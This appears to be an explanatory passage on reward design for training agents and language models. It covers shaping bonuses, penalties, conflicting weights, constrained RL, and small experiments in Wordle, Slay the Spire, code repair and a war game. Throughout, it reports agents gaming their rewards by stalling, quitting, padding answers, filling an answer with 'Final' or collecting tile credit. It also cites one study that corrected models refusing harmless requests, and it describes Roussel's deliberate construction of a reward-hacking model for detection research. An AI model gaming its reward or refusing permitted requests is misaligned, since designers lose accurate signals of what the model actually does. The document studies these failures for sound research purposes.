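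The best value of the weight λ was 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above. Auzina and colleagues explain that the bonus has no upper limit while the outcome reward does, so the two need to be of similar size.

They also compared ways of handling drops in belief. Ignoring the drops, as the formula does, worked best, because large negative values otherwise outweighed the outcome reward. But gains and losses then no longer cancel, and that cancellation is what makes a potential safe. If the model's belief in the right word falls by one unit and then recovers, the model earns a unit for the recovery without having lost one for the fall. In principle it could do this repeatedly, like the StarCraft agents that waited for shields to regrow, although the penalties for long games and repeated questions reduce the benefit.

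Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train models that search the web before answering a question. They reward the rise in the probability of the right answer, not in its logarithm, so the total reward for an attempt cannot exceed 1. In the eight-word position with two guesses left, a candidate earns 0.125, FILMS 0.5 and FERNS 0.625. Each figure is the chance of winning minus the starting probability of 0.125, because the probability of the right word after the first guess is also the chance that the last guess will be correct.

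The same measure would wrongly favour FILMS on the last guess. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving the final turn for an answer, which earns only the outcome reward. This works for a search agent because searching and answering are separate actions, while a Wordle guess does both.

The agent keeps what it earned for the earlier turns even if its answer is wrong. This is partly intended, since the bonus is meant to let the agent learn from failures. *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a similar reward, relies on these earlier rewards when every attempt in a group breaks the required answer format, because the outcome reward then gives the agent nothing to learn from. But only the reward for the final turn gives the agent an incentive to report what it has found.

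*CIGPO* measures information gain with a frozen copy of the model. Wang et al. and Auzina et al. use the model being trained, so their measurement changes as the model learns.

The methods differ in how much they credit an action for its later effects. *CIGPO* credits a search only for the information it brings immediately. Wang and colleagues add the discounted rewards of later turns, so a search that leads to a better one gets some of the credit. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users for missing details, adds an estimate of what each question leads to, on the grounds that the immediate gain "ignores downstream consequences". It also caps the immediate gain so that one very productive question doesn't obscure the differences among the rest.

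All these rewards require a known correct answer during training. This seriously limits their use for long-range strategy, because a negotiation or a business plan has no such answer. Auzina and colleagues point out that measuring belief in a single answer may also discourage variety in tasks with several good solutions. *InfoPO* instead credits a turn when the feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. This can reward a useful question whose answer nobody knew in advance, but it can also reward a question whose answer misleads the agent, since that changes its behaviour too.

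## Penalties, and how the weights of several reward terms conflict

A penalty is a negative reward for something the designer doesn't want, usually an illegal move, wasted time or a loss. Penalties can look easier to get right than bonuses, because a program can often detect a bad move without being able to find a good one. For example, it can check whether a Wordle guess is a real word even if it can't work out what to guess next.

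Penalties for time can make learning much faster. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, who compared two rewards for reaching a goal. One gave 1 at the goal and 0 before it, and the other gave −1 for every step until the goal. For a learner whose estimates all start at zero, the first reward could make learning time grow exponentially with the number of situations, while the second kept it at most proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. With the goal reward, the learner can't tell which actions are better until it first reaches the goal, so it wanders. With the step penalty, each action it tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps moving into new territory.

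In that task, the episode ended only at the goal, so the agent could stop the penalties only by reaching it. In many strategic tasks, the agent can end the episode more easily, for example by resigning or submitting an empty answer.

### When quitting pays better than playing

Suppose an agent wins with probability p and gets W for a win. It pays c for each of T turns, or a single penalty q if it quits at the start. Playing pays only if

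$$pW - cT > -q$$

Suppose a new Wordle agent wins 5% of its games, a win earns a reward of 1, each game lasts six turns, and quitting carries no penalty. If c is the penalty per guess, playing is better than quitting only when 0.05 − 6c > 0, so c must stay below about 0.008. A penalty of 0.01 per guess already makes quitting the better choice, even though it is only 1% of the reward for winning.

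The threshold rises with skill. An agent that wins 90% of its games would still gain by playing at any penalty below 0.15 per guess. With a penalty of 0.01, then, the best policy is to play well, but a beginner must first get through a stage in which quitting earns more. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves a related condition for the best policy, that the weight on the cost of each step must be smaller than the final reward divided by the number of steps. This is the inequality above with p = 1 and q = 0. Here it would allow a penalty of up to 0.167 per guess, twenty times the beginner's threshold.

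Penalties for losing can also make quitting the better choice. If a win earns a reward of 1, a loss −1 and quitting 0, an agent should play only when it wins more than half its games. If every game must end in a win or a loss, the penalty is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

A very small time penalty satisfies the inequality but, as with tile credit, doesn't solve the problem in GRPO, because in a group without a win, the attempts that quit earliest still get a positive advantage.

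One remedy is to make the penalty for quitting at least as large as the penalty for losing a full game, so that q is at least cT. Playing then has a higher expected reward than quitting for any chance of winning above zero. Another remedy is to shrink the reward for a slow win, as discounting does, instead of subtracting a penalty. In *Divide-Fuse-Conquer*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined the two when they trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 18 text games. Their *hasty-action penalty* divides the reward of 1 for a win by the number of steps, so solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in seven moves earns 0.14 and solving it in fourteen earns 0.07. The reward is 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and −2 for an answer in an invalid format. A slow win still scores higher than a draw or a loss, and refusing to give a valid move scores lowest.

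Like discounting, though, this reward can favour a quick gamble over a slow but certain win. A certain win in 20 steps is worth 0.05, while a 30% chance of winning in five steps, with a draw otherwise, is worth 0.06. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty separately in only one game, a harder version of Tower of Hanoi. The win rate improved modestly and the model's responses grew longer, which they interpret as more deliberate thinking. The penalty applies to moves, not words, so the model can think longer before each move without reducing its reward.

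### Penalties for breaking rules

Some rules have little to do with whether the agent succeeds. An agent that makes phone calls for a customer might settle a billing dispute faster by calling outside business hours or skipping an identity check. An outcome reward can't discourage these shortcuts, and may encourage them if they work.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language models to follow such rules. A program checks each action and penalizes any that breaks a rule, and the models still receive the outcome reward. In simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, models trained on the outcome reward alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalty brought violations close to zero, and success stayed high.

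They also tested a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer and can do damage such as deleting a database. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the model issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. It succeeded in 9.7% of episodes, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the model rarely succeeds even without the penalty, so this test can't show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable one.

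When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the *inaction trap*, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. To avoid it, they advise penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. They also pair each penalty with a reward for the action that follows the rule, such as checking a customer's identity before making a change. A few scripted demonstrations ensure that the agent encounters that action early in training. Without these additions, the penalty didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

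Li and Shi argue that penalties are more dependable than rewards for progress because a program can always detect a bad move. This holds for calling outside business hours but not for most strategic mistakes. Losing a queen in chess may be a blunder or the start of a winning attack, and to tell which, a program would need the value of the position, just as it would to give accurate partial credit.

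### Four terms and two guesses

A practical reward usually has several terms, and the designer must give each one a weight. The eight-word position shows how these weights interact. Suppose earlier guesses have turned I, G, H and T green, and the reward has four terms:

- W for a win
- g for each green tile in a guess that doesn't win, and half as much for each yellow one
- b for each bit of information gained
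- a penalty of k for each known green letter that a guess doesn't put back in its place

Each term has a sensible purpose. The last one, for example, discourages guesses that ignore the clues. FILMS keeps the I in place but drops G, H and T, so it receives a penalty of 3k, while a candidate receives none.

The table adds up what each plan earns on average. It counts a yellow tile as half a green one.

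| Guesses left | Plan | Wins | Green tiles | Bits | Green letters dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One candidate, then another | 0.25 | 6.5 | 1.061 | 0 |
| Two | FILMS, then the best remaining word | 0.625 | 2.81 | 2.406 | 3 |
| One | A candidate | 0.125 | 3.5 | 0.544 | 0 |
| One | FILMS | 0 | 1.31 | 2 | 3 |

The tile counts and the first-guess bits come from the earlier calculations. The bits for a whole plan also include the information from the last guess. In the first plan, both candidates are wrong 6/8 of the time, leaving six words, so the plan gains 3 − 6/8 × log₂ 6 = 1.061 bits. FILMS followed by a wrong word leaves three words 3/8 of the time, so that plan gains 3 − 3/8 × log₂ 3 = 2.406 bits.

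With two guesses left, the agent should open with FILMS rather than a candidate. Subtracting the first row from the second shows when the reward agrees:

$$0.375W + 1.344b > 3.69g + 3k$$

With one guess left, it should guess a candidate, so the last two rows give

$$0.125W + 2.19g + 3k > 1.456b$$

The first condition sets a minimum for the information bonus b, and the second sets a maximum. With W = 1, g = 0.2 and k = 0, b must be above (0.7375 − 0.375)/1.344, or about 0.27, and below (0.125 + 0.4375)/1.456, or about 0.39. A designer who picks 0.33 gets the right guess in both cases.

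Suppose the designer notices the agent wasting guesses elsewhere in the game and adds a small penalty, k = 0.1, for dropping green letters. The penalty raises both limits on b, which must now lie between about 0.49 and 0.59, a range that doesn't overlap the old one. With b still at 0.33, the agent goes back to opening with a candidate, even though the designer didn't change the terms that had fixed the opening.

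Sometimes no value of a single weight meets every condition. If g rises from 0.2 to 0.3 with W = 1 and k = 0, b has to be above 0.54 for the first condition and below 0.54 for the second. These bounds are rounded, and no value of b satisfies both exact bounds. Even at g = 0.2, a workable range for b exists only because the comparison leaves out FERNS, the best opening. FERNS earns less tile credit than FILMS and overtakes it only if b is above 0.47, which is too high for the last guess. Doubling the win reward restores a workable range for b, between about 0.11 and 0.47.

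The outcome reward alone needs no such tuning. With g, b and k all zero, the two conditions become 0.375W > 0 and 0.125W > 0, which hold for any positive W. The designer added the other terms to help an agent that seldom wins, and then had to balance each one against the rest.

Potential-based shaping avoids part of this problem. The sum of two potentials is also a potential, so a designer can combine tile credit and information in this form, with any weights, without changing the best policy. Poor weights can then only slow learning. The penalty for dropping green letters doesn't fit this form as it stands, because it depends on the guess and later rewards don't cancel it.

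### A Wordle reward with fifteen terms

Charbel's *I Taught a 4B Parameter LLM to Play Wordle on a Mac* describes training Gemma-3 4B, a small Google language model, with GRPO on a laptop. The model had no expert games to imitate, so it had to learn both the rules and the strategy from the reward. The reward had fifteen terms, including penalties for repeating a word, ignoring a clue, taking another turn and writing at length, and bonuses for trying new letters and ruling out words.

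Two of the reward terms conflicted. One penalised a guess that failed to put a known green letter in its place, which teaches the model to respect the clues. The other penalised a guess that put the letter there again, which encourages the model to try a new letter in that position. Every guess incurs one of these penalties for each known green letter, so only the difference between them affects the model's choice. That difference plays the role of k in the inequalities above. If the first penalty is larger, k is positive and the reward discourages openings like FILMS. If the second is larger, k is negative and the reward favours FILMS more, including on the last guess, where it can't win.

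In early runs, the model learned to avoid playing by filling its answer with the word "Final", which sometimes earned a smaller penalty than a guess that contradicted the clues. This meant that q in the inaction condition was too low. Charbel then set a penalty of 200 for any answer without a valid guess, which made refusing to play worse than any way of losing.

In GRPO, a penalty this large shrinks the differences between the advantages of valid guesses. Suppose a group has three valid guesses that earn 0, 5 and 10, and one invalid answer that earns −200. The standard deviation of the four rewards is about 89, so the best and worst valid guesses get advantages of 0.63 and 0.52, only 0.11 apart. Without the invalid answer, they would be 2.45 apart. Until the model stops giving invalid answers, it learns from groups like this to produce a valid word, but learns almost nothing about which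 word to choose.

Charbel's first attempt to train the model on whole games failed because the model almost never won. Training worked when he started with games that already had one guess made, then moved to games with zero to four guesses made. He then tested the model on 150 new games.

| Start of the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier guesses | 4.7% | 16.0% |
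| Some guesses already made | 16.0% | 31.3% |

These figures mean that wins rose from 7 to 24 and from 24 to 47, which is too much to be luck. The model still won far less often than the simple program by White and colleagues, which guessed any word that fit the clues and won nearly every game. Charbel credits the information-based rewards with teaching the model to use guesses to gather information. But he didn't train a comparison model on a simpler reward, so the gain may come as much from the easier starting positions as from any of the fifteen terms.

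### Whether simpler rewards work better

A bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen made the comparison that the Wordle project lacked, though on arithmetic instead of a game. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. He compared three rewards, with five training runs for each:

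- The simple reward gave a weight of 0.8 to a correct answer and 0.2 to the required format.
- The second kept the 0.8 for correctness, reduced the format weight to 0.05 and added terms for length (0.1) and for avoiding repetition (0.05).
- The third lowered the weight on correctness to 0.7 and added 0.1 for phrases such as "Step 1" and "First".

Average accuracy was 48.4% with the simple reward, 22.8% with the second and 29.9% with the third. Three of the five runs with the second reward collapsed. Pradipta reports that the models had learned to write long answers with no content, and concludes that extra terms often hurt because they pull training in different directions.

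The weights suggest a more specific cause. The length term raised the score of a wrong answer from −0.9 if it was very short to −0.1 if it reached 500 tokens, so after weighting, padding could raise a wrong answer's reward by up to 0.08. The repetition term, which Pradipta included to prevent such padding, could subtract at most 0.05. Both amounts are small compared with the 0.8 for a correct answer. But when all six answers in a group are wrong, GRPO magnifies whatever small differences remain, so training pushed the model towards longer answers.

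The third reward had the most terms and did better than the second, so the number of terms can't explain the results by itself. Pradipta changed several weights at once and didn't test each term separately. Some of his figures are also hard to reconcile. With the third reward, nearly all answers contained step-by-step phrases, and he reports that about half of the answers with such phrases were correct, yet overall accuracy was only 29.9%. A safer finding is that 64.9% of answers under the simple reward contained these phrases although that reward had no term for them, so something else led the model to work in steps.

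*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a more elaborate reward succeeded. A 7-billion-parameter model initially solved one mathematics competition problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training it on that problem raised the rate to 10.2% when the reward was only for the right answer, and to 92.2% when the reward gave partial credit for five steps of the solution.

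Clay and colleagues designed this reward to close several loopholes. Equal credit for each step could teach the model to complete three steps and stop, so they made the later steps worth more (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25). To keep the model from repeating an early step for credit, they subtracted 0.3 from any attempt that went in circles without reaching the answer. An attempt that didn't present a final answer in the required form lost 0.5. They then raised any negative total to zero.

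That floor keeps the penalties from causing inaction, since no attempt can earn less than one that does nothing. The penalties also can't make a failure score higher than a success, because a correct answer always earns 1 and anything else earns at most 0.6. The second and third GSM8K rewards also scored a correct answer well above a failure, but they ranked failures by length, a poor measure of how close the model came to solving the problem, while the steps in Clay and colleagues' reward measured that closeness directly.

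They could write such accurate steps because they had the full solution to the one problem they trained and tested the model on. They didn't try the reward without the loop penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

### Setting limits instead of weights

For some terms, a designer can say what result they want more easily than what weight would produce it. "At most 1% of guesses may be invalid" is a clear instruction, while a penalty of 0.3 or 200 per invalid guess is a means of getting there that the designer has to find by trial. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets the designer state the limit. The algorithm maximises the main reward J_R while keeping a cost J_C, such as the share of invalid guesses, at or below a limit d. It does this by giving the cost an adjustable weight, the *multiplier* λ:

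$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

After each round of training, the algorithm compares the cost with the limit and changes the multiplier by a small step α:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

If the limit on invalid guesses is 1% and 10% are invalid, the multiplier on the penalty grows. Once fewer than 1% are invalid, it shrinks, unlike a fixed penalty, so an agent that has become too timid can start acting again. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare the multiplier to a thermostat. It can't give the agent a reason to act, however, so a beginner that never wins still needs help from somewhere else.

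Beigi and colleagues compared a fixed penalty with a limit enforced by a multiplier for correcting language models that had learned to exploit their rewards, for example by padding their answers or refusing harmless requests. The fixed penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the limit reduced them to 8.8%. In a separate test with a known true reward, the fixed penalty raised the score from 3.52 to 4.38, and the limit raised it to 4.35. The limit did about as well as a tuned penalty without the tuning, although the researchers still had to choose how much exploitation to tolerate.

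Multipliers need some care in GRPO because of the same division that made the −200 penalty outweigh the other rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a trainer adds up all the terms before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other term. Raising a multiplier to enforce one limit can therefore weaken the enforcement of another.

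They solve this by standardising each term separately within the group before combining them. Suppose that, in the earlier group of four answers, the invalid answer scores 0 for guess quality and the −200 belongs to a separate format term. The best and worst valid guesses are then 2.4 apart on the quality term, before weighting, instead of 0.11. The size of the format penalty no longer matters, because standardising gives the same result for −200 as for −2.

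Girgis and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a limit of 1% on each. Training was more stable than when they combined the rewards first. They also report better compliance with the limits in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without a loss of performance. They acknowledge that the method no longer optimises exactly the original weighted sum. A trivial difference in one term can count as much as a large difference in another, because standardising gives both the same spread.

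A designer can't generally run such an algorithm once and reuse its final multipliers as fixed weights. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the assumption that this works the "scalarization fallacy". Suppose an agent can play each game in a risky way that wins 60% of the time or a safe way that wins 40%, and the designer allows risky play in at most 10% of games. The best policy is to play one game in ten the risky way, which wins 42% overall. If a win is worth 1 and each risky game carries a fixed penalty, the agent does best by always taking the risk when the penalty is below 0.2 and by always playing safe when it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the two are worth the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to choose the right mixture over either extreme.

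This is a concrete case of Skalse and Abate's result that an ordinary reward generally can't express the goal of maximising one quantity while keeping another at or above a minimum. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy, and shows that standard multiplier methods can also fail on such problems. Its solution is to let the agent see the current multipliers and to keep updating them after training. In the example above, the multiplier would rise after a run of risky games, and the agent would switch to safe play until the multiplier fell again. Like the army at the second gate, the agent then needs a memory of how it has been playing.

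Whether a limit helps depends on its rule. A ban on invalid words would leave both FILMS and the candidates available, so the outcome reward could still rank them correctly, but banning guesses that drop green letters would rule out FILMS and FERNS. Wordle's optional hard mode has this rule, and in the eight-word position it lowers the best possible chance of winning from 75% to 25%.

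## Experiments that trained the same agent under several versions of a reward

Calculations like those for the eight-word position show which policy a reward favours, but not which policy training will produce. Finding that out requires changing only the reward and training the agent again. The comparisons below come from students and people working alone, mostly with small models and short tasks.

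### Three rewards for one card game

In the card game Slay the Spire 2, the player fights a series of enemies. Each turn, the player draws five cards and has three units of energy to spend on attacks, defences and lasting effects. The enemies then take actions that the game has already shown the player. In *Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer describes training an agent on single fights of 20 to 30 steps. At each step, the agent either played a card or ended its turn. The developer used three successive rewards.

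The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a value function alongside the policy. PPO makes an action more likely if the results are better than the value function predicted, so, unlike GRPO, it doesn't need a group of attempts at the same problem.

The first reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The untrained agent won 1–2% of its fights, and after thousands of fights it still played more or less at random. *Reinforcement Learning, Grounded In One Project* (2026) describes later training code that may explain this, if the early runs used similar settings. The code updates the policy after every 16 fights, and at a 2% win rate, 72% of these batches contain no win. Until the value function can identify good positions, the outcome signal also weakens by about 6% for each action it passes back through, so the first card of a 25-action fight gets about a fifth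 of the signal.

The second reward subtracted a little for each point of health lost and added a little for each enemy killed. The agent now won 40–50% of its fights, but fights that a reasonable player finishes in five or six turns lasted more than 40 turns. Enemies attack when the agent ends its turn, so it put off ending its turn by playing its whole hand, including useless cards. Harmful effects built up during these long fights and often killed it. The win rate looked plausible for a while, and the developer first noticed the problem in a graph of fight length.

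The developer's explanation is that the reward penalised health lost per step, not per fight. But the return adds up the penalties over the whole fight, so spreading the same damage over more turns reduces the total penalty only through discounting. With the later code's discount factor of 0.99, damage after 160 actions lowers the return about a quarter as much as the same damage after 25. Discounting therefore encourages an agent to delay penalties as well as to collect rewards sooner.

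The third reward had three parts:

- Losing health cost twice the share of full health lost.
- Ending a turn cost 0.01.
- A win earned 1 plus the share of health remaining, and a loss earned −1.

With the third reward, the agent won 70–85% of its fights in 4–8 turns, and the developer kept that version. It isn't clear which change was responsible. The developer credits the turn penalty, but for a character with 70 health, each point saved in a winning fight is worth 3/70, or 0.043, which is more than the penalty for four extra turns. Discounting the win reward probably mattered more. Delaying a win worth 2 by one turn of four actions reduces its value by about 0.08, eight times the turn penalty. As the developer lists it, the second reward had no term for winning, so restoring one may have stopped the stalling. The developer trained each version for only an hour or two and gives the win rates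 as ranges, without the number of test fights.

A comment in the code lists example totals for the third reward.

| Fight, starting with 70 health | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Win in 3 turns with no damage | 1.97 |
| Win in 5 turns, losing 20 health | 1.09 |
| Win in 8 turns, losing 60 health | −0.65 |
| Loss | −1.00 |

The first three totals follow from the formula, but the last one leaves out the damage a losing agent takes before the final blow. An agent that loses 60 health over eight turns and then dies gets about −2.8. An agent that always wins narrowly averages −0.65, while one that wins half its fights unharmed and loses the other half this way averages about −0.4. The second agent therefore scores higher, although it wins half as often.

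Nothing suggests that the trained agent made this trade, but the example shows that the designer had to decide how much to value health relative to winning. In the full game, health matters because the player needs it for later fights, and a single fight gives no information about them.

### From a single fight to the whole game

A full game has about 40 fights, and the player collects new cards between them. The developer's companion article, *Slay the Spire 2* (2026), notes that a card chosen early may decide the game much later, and describes that longer horizon as "currently out of scope". The win rate of 70–85% also comes from the easiest of 13 training stages, in which the agent plays a starter deck against a single ordinary enemy. If an agent had an 85% chance of winning each fight, independent of the others, it would survive 40 in a row about once in 670 games.

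According to *Training an RL Agent to Play Slay the Spire 2*, the agent later reached the last stage, which has many more cards and stronger enemies, after more than 800,000 simulated fights. The third reward was still in use in April 2026, which is some evidence that it wasn't tuned only to the easiest fights. But the project page gives no win rate for the harder stages.

In *AscensionAI Technical Writeup*, Chan (2026) tried to train agents to play the whole of the first Slay the Spire. His reward grew to 16 terms, some of which compensated for others. The penalty for lost health encouraged agents to rest even when they were nearly healthy, so he added a reward for upgrading a card at the rest site instead. Agents lost about 31 health on average in a fight with elite enemies, a penalty of about 2.5, but those that fought more elites did better against the first boss. Chan therefore added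 a reward of 4 for winning such a fight.

After he added rewards for particular bosses, the agent's success rate against bosses fell from 31.1% to 21.7%. He had also weakened the term that kept the agent close to a hand-written player it had imitated, so the new rewards may not have caused the drop. Even if all 200 games in each test had reached a boss, the difference would be only about two standard errors. No game in his published tests ended in a full victory.

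Chan eventually concluded that "reward shaping alone was the wrong lever". The agent could see only a summary of its deck, and a fixed program chose which cards to remove or upgrade, so no reward could improve those choices. Chan let the agent see how many copies of each card it had and decide which to remove or upgrade.

After this change, the existing flat bonus for removing a card would have rewarded the agent for removing good ones, so Chan replaced it with the change in the deck's average quality. Removing a curse adds 0.31 to the reward, while removing one of the best cards subtracts 0.27. He describes this as potential-based shaping, but his formula lets the agent keep the credit when the game ends, so the guarantee for such shaping doesn't strictly apply. After a day and a half of training, the agent's results had not improved.

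### A controller that stopped finishing

A 2026 student project compared three rewards for training an agent to repair faulty Python programs. The agent was a *controller*, a network of about 7,000 parameters that chose each step from eight actions, such as editing the program, running its tests or stopping. It could take at most 20 steps per program. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote the code, but the project trained only the controller.

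- The sparse reward gave 1 if the controller stopped when the program passed every test it could see.
- The cost-aware reward also charged the controller at the end for the text generated and the tests run.
- The shaped reward added eight terms to the sparse one, including 0.02 for testing after an edit, 0.05 for each test that stopped failing and 0.05 for each valid new test.

For each reward, the students used PPO to train five controllers that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. They then tested the controllers on 29 other problems. The table gives success rates averaged over the middle half of the runs, which reduces the influence of outliers.

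| Controller | Success rate | Calls to the language model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 48.3% | 3.2 |
| Sparse reward | 73.6% | 4.8 |
| Cost-aware reward | 78.2% | 3.4 |
| Shaped reward | 0% | 9.0 |
| None, one attempt by the language model | 79.3% | 1.0 |

All five controllers trained with the shaped reward ended with a success rate of zero. By then they were running tests on 31% of steps and choosing to stop on only 4%, compared with 8% and 19% under the cost-aware reward. Four of the five had reached success rates of 80–90% on a smaller test set after about nine updates, so a designer who ended training at that point would have accepted the reward.

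The students had closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the controllers still collapsed. Other loopholes remained. The reward has no penalty for a repaired test that starts failing again, so in principle a controller could earn reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same program, like the StarCraft agents that waited for shields to regrow. Ten new tests that each exposed the bug would earn 1.5, before small penalties for excess tests, which is more than the 1 for finishing.

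The controllers had probably changed less than the success rate of zero suggests. A 4% chance of stopping at each step gives a 56% chance of stopping within 20 steps, so they were still ending roughly half their training episodes themselves. In the final test, however, their choices were deterministic. If each controller always took its most likely action, it would never have stopped, because stopping had a probability of only 4%.

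The students describe the sparse-reward controllers as frozen. The controllers' choices stayed close to random, with 94.7% of the maximum possible entropy, and each update changed the policy about 8,000 times less than the training algorithm allowed. But the second figure covers only the last five updates, when the learning rate was close to zero, and the average change over the whole run was about 50 times larger. The late updates were almost as small under the shaped reward, so their size doesn't show that the sparse reward caused the freeze. The sparse-reward controllers also did much better than random choices, so they had learned something in their 4,000 training steps.

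### A war game in which both sides waited

In a two-player game, stalling can suit both players. In *MiniHedgemony*, another student report, Wang and Soatto simplified a war game that the research organisation RAND had developed for defence planners. An attacker and a defender allocate limited resources over 20 turns. They move at the same time, and neither sees everything the other does. The agents first trained for 150 million steps against rule-based opponents, then against saved earlier versions of the other side.

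Wang and Soatto compared the game's own scoring with two modified rewards meant to produce different styles of play. One penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the other penalised unnecessary or expensive actions. With the original scoring, later agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. With the modified rewards, the agents often played passively and let the game run out of time. Wang and Soatto needed later agents to reliably beat earlier ones before they could compare styles, and neither modified reward met that condition.

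Their explanation is that the game already rewards caution, so the extra terms counted it twice. Such terms can lead both sides to wait. Suppose two evenly matched players get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if time runs out. Fighting and waiting are then worth the same on average. If a loss scores −2 instead, fighting averages −0.5. If the original scores stay but each side loses 0.1 for fighting, it averages −0.1. Either change makes both players prefer to wait, unless one of them can gain by attacking a passive opponent. The players then share an interest in avoiding a fight, whereas under the original scoring one player's gain was the other's loss.

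The report doesn't give the size of the extra terms or the number of training runs, so a smaller penalty might have worked. An earlier version of the training method also collapsed and only partly recovered, and the students had to add a penalty for large policy changes to stabilise it. The modified rewards may therefore have failed partly because they made training less stable, even if passive play wasn't the best policy under them.

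### Seven failed attempts to produce a hacker

Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, instead wanted an agent that was definitely hacking its reward, so that he could test ways of detecting such agents. He used a language model with half a billion parameters and a version of Wordle with 156 possible words. The model first learned to imitate a scripted player, because it won too rarely to learn from GRPO alone. All the later models started from this *ancestor*.

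Roussel wanted rewards that looked reasonable but had a flaw, so he tested each candidate before training on it. A competent agent had to score at least 1.5 times as much as random play. The reward also had to correlate at 0.30 or higher with *graded truth*, his measure of the true objective, which gives a higher score for winning in fewer guesses.

| Credit for coloured tiles | Competent agent's score relative to random play | Correlation with graded truth | Passed |
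|---|---|---|---|
| Green worth twice as much as yellow | 2.41 | 0.75 | yes |
| Green and yellow worth the same | 1.91 | 0.72 | yes |
| Yellow worth more than green | 1.72 | 0.67 | yes |
| Yellow only | 0.79 | −0.16 | no |

These tests averaged the tile credit over the guesses in a game. Roussel counted a trained model as a hacker if it had higher average tile credit and lower graded truth than the ancestor.

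The first four GRPO runs used averaged credit, and none produced a model that hacked the reward. The model won 66.5% of its games with equal credit for green and yellow tiles and 68% with more credit for yellow, compared with 57.5% for the ancestor. It earned more tile credit by playing better.

For the fifth run, Roussel went back to the first reward in the table but switched to summed credit, which favours longer games. This run still produced a better player.

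To find out why, he calculated how much an agent could gain by collecting tiles instead of trying to win. With averaged credit, the gain was only about 0.03 for the first reward and 0.04 for the yellow-heavy one. He couldn't give yellow even more weight, because the yellow-only reward had failed his test.

The sixth run therefore combined summed credit with the yellow-heavy reward. A realistic tile collector could now earn 3.2–3.4 per game, about 1.2 more than the 2.0–2.1 a fast solver could earn. This 1.2 is a total per game, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.04, which is an average per guess. Relative to what normal play earns, the advantage rose from about 9% to about 60%. Longer games had already earned more reward in the ancestor's own play, with about 1.06 for games lasting two guesses and about 2.00 for those lasting six.

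Partway through the sixth run, games lengthened to six guesses and the reward rose to 2.75. By the end, games had shortened to 3.75 guesses and the reward had fallen to 1.73. Roussel suspected the *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, so he removed it for the seventh run, but that run didn't produce a hacker either.

He attributes the first five failures mainly to the small advantage of exploiting the reward. He attributes the last two to the ancestor's skill at normal play and to GRPO's reliance on the model's own games, but he didn't test these explanations separately. In the sixth run, the reward fell as the tile collecting disappeared, so training had moved away from a policy that earned more reward. This failure of learning doesn't show that the reward was safe. Alternatively, the model may never have learned to collect tiles. If each figure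 recorded during training came from a single group of games, all with the same secret word, a difficult word could have caused the temporary rise.

The sixth run also ended after 100 groups of games, and the model hadn't changed much. Roussel measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well games played by a normally trained model represented the behaviour of each of the other models. The sixth model scored 0.48, which is closer to the 0.64 of a harmless variant than to the 0.00 of the reward-hacking models he later built.

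His test for hacking may also have missed some exploitation. It used average tile credit even for models trained on summed credit, so it could overlook a model that had only learned to prolong its games. In the seventh run, the win rate stayed at 60.5% while graded truth fell from 0.297 to 0.278, so the wins came later on average. Summed credit encourages later wins, although the change is small enough to be chance.

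### Building a hacker by imitation

Roussel finally produced models that hacked the reward by training the model to imitate a scripted player, which chose words for the credit they earned under the yellow-heavy reward. One of these models hardly tried to win and won only 12.5% of its games. For a subtler version, he changed the script so that the player collected tiles for the first four or five guesses and then tried to win. He compared this model with the ancestor on the same 200 secret words.

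| | Ancestor | Hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.530 | 0.645 |
| Graded truth | 0.245 | 0.207 |
| Average tile credit | 0.390 | 0.527 |
| Guesses per game | 5.01 | 5.35 |

A designer who looked only at the win rate would prefer the hacker, and would be right by Wordle's usual standard of winning within six guesses. The share of guesses that fitted the earlier clues fell from 0.528 to 0.412, but FILMS doesn't fit them either and is still a good opening in the eight-word position. Whether this model is hacking therefore depends on how much the designer values speed. Some of its extra wins may come from additional practice. The ancestor's graded truth rose to 0.527 when Roussel gave it another round of imitating the ordinary scripted player, with no tile collecting.

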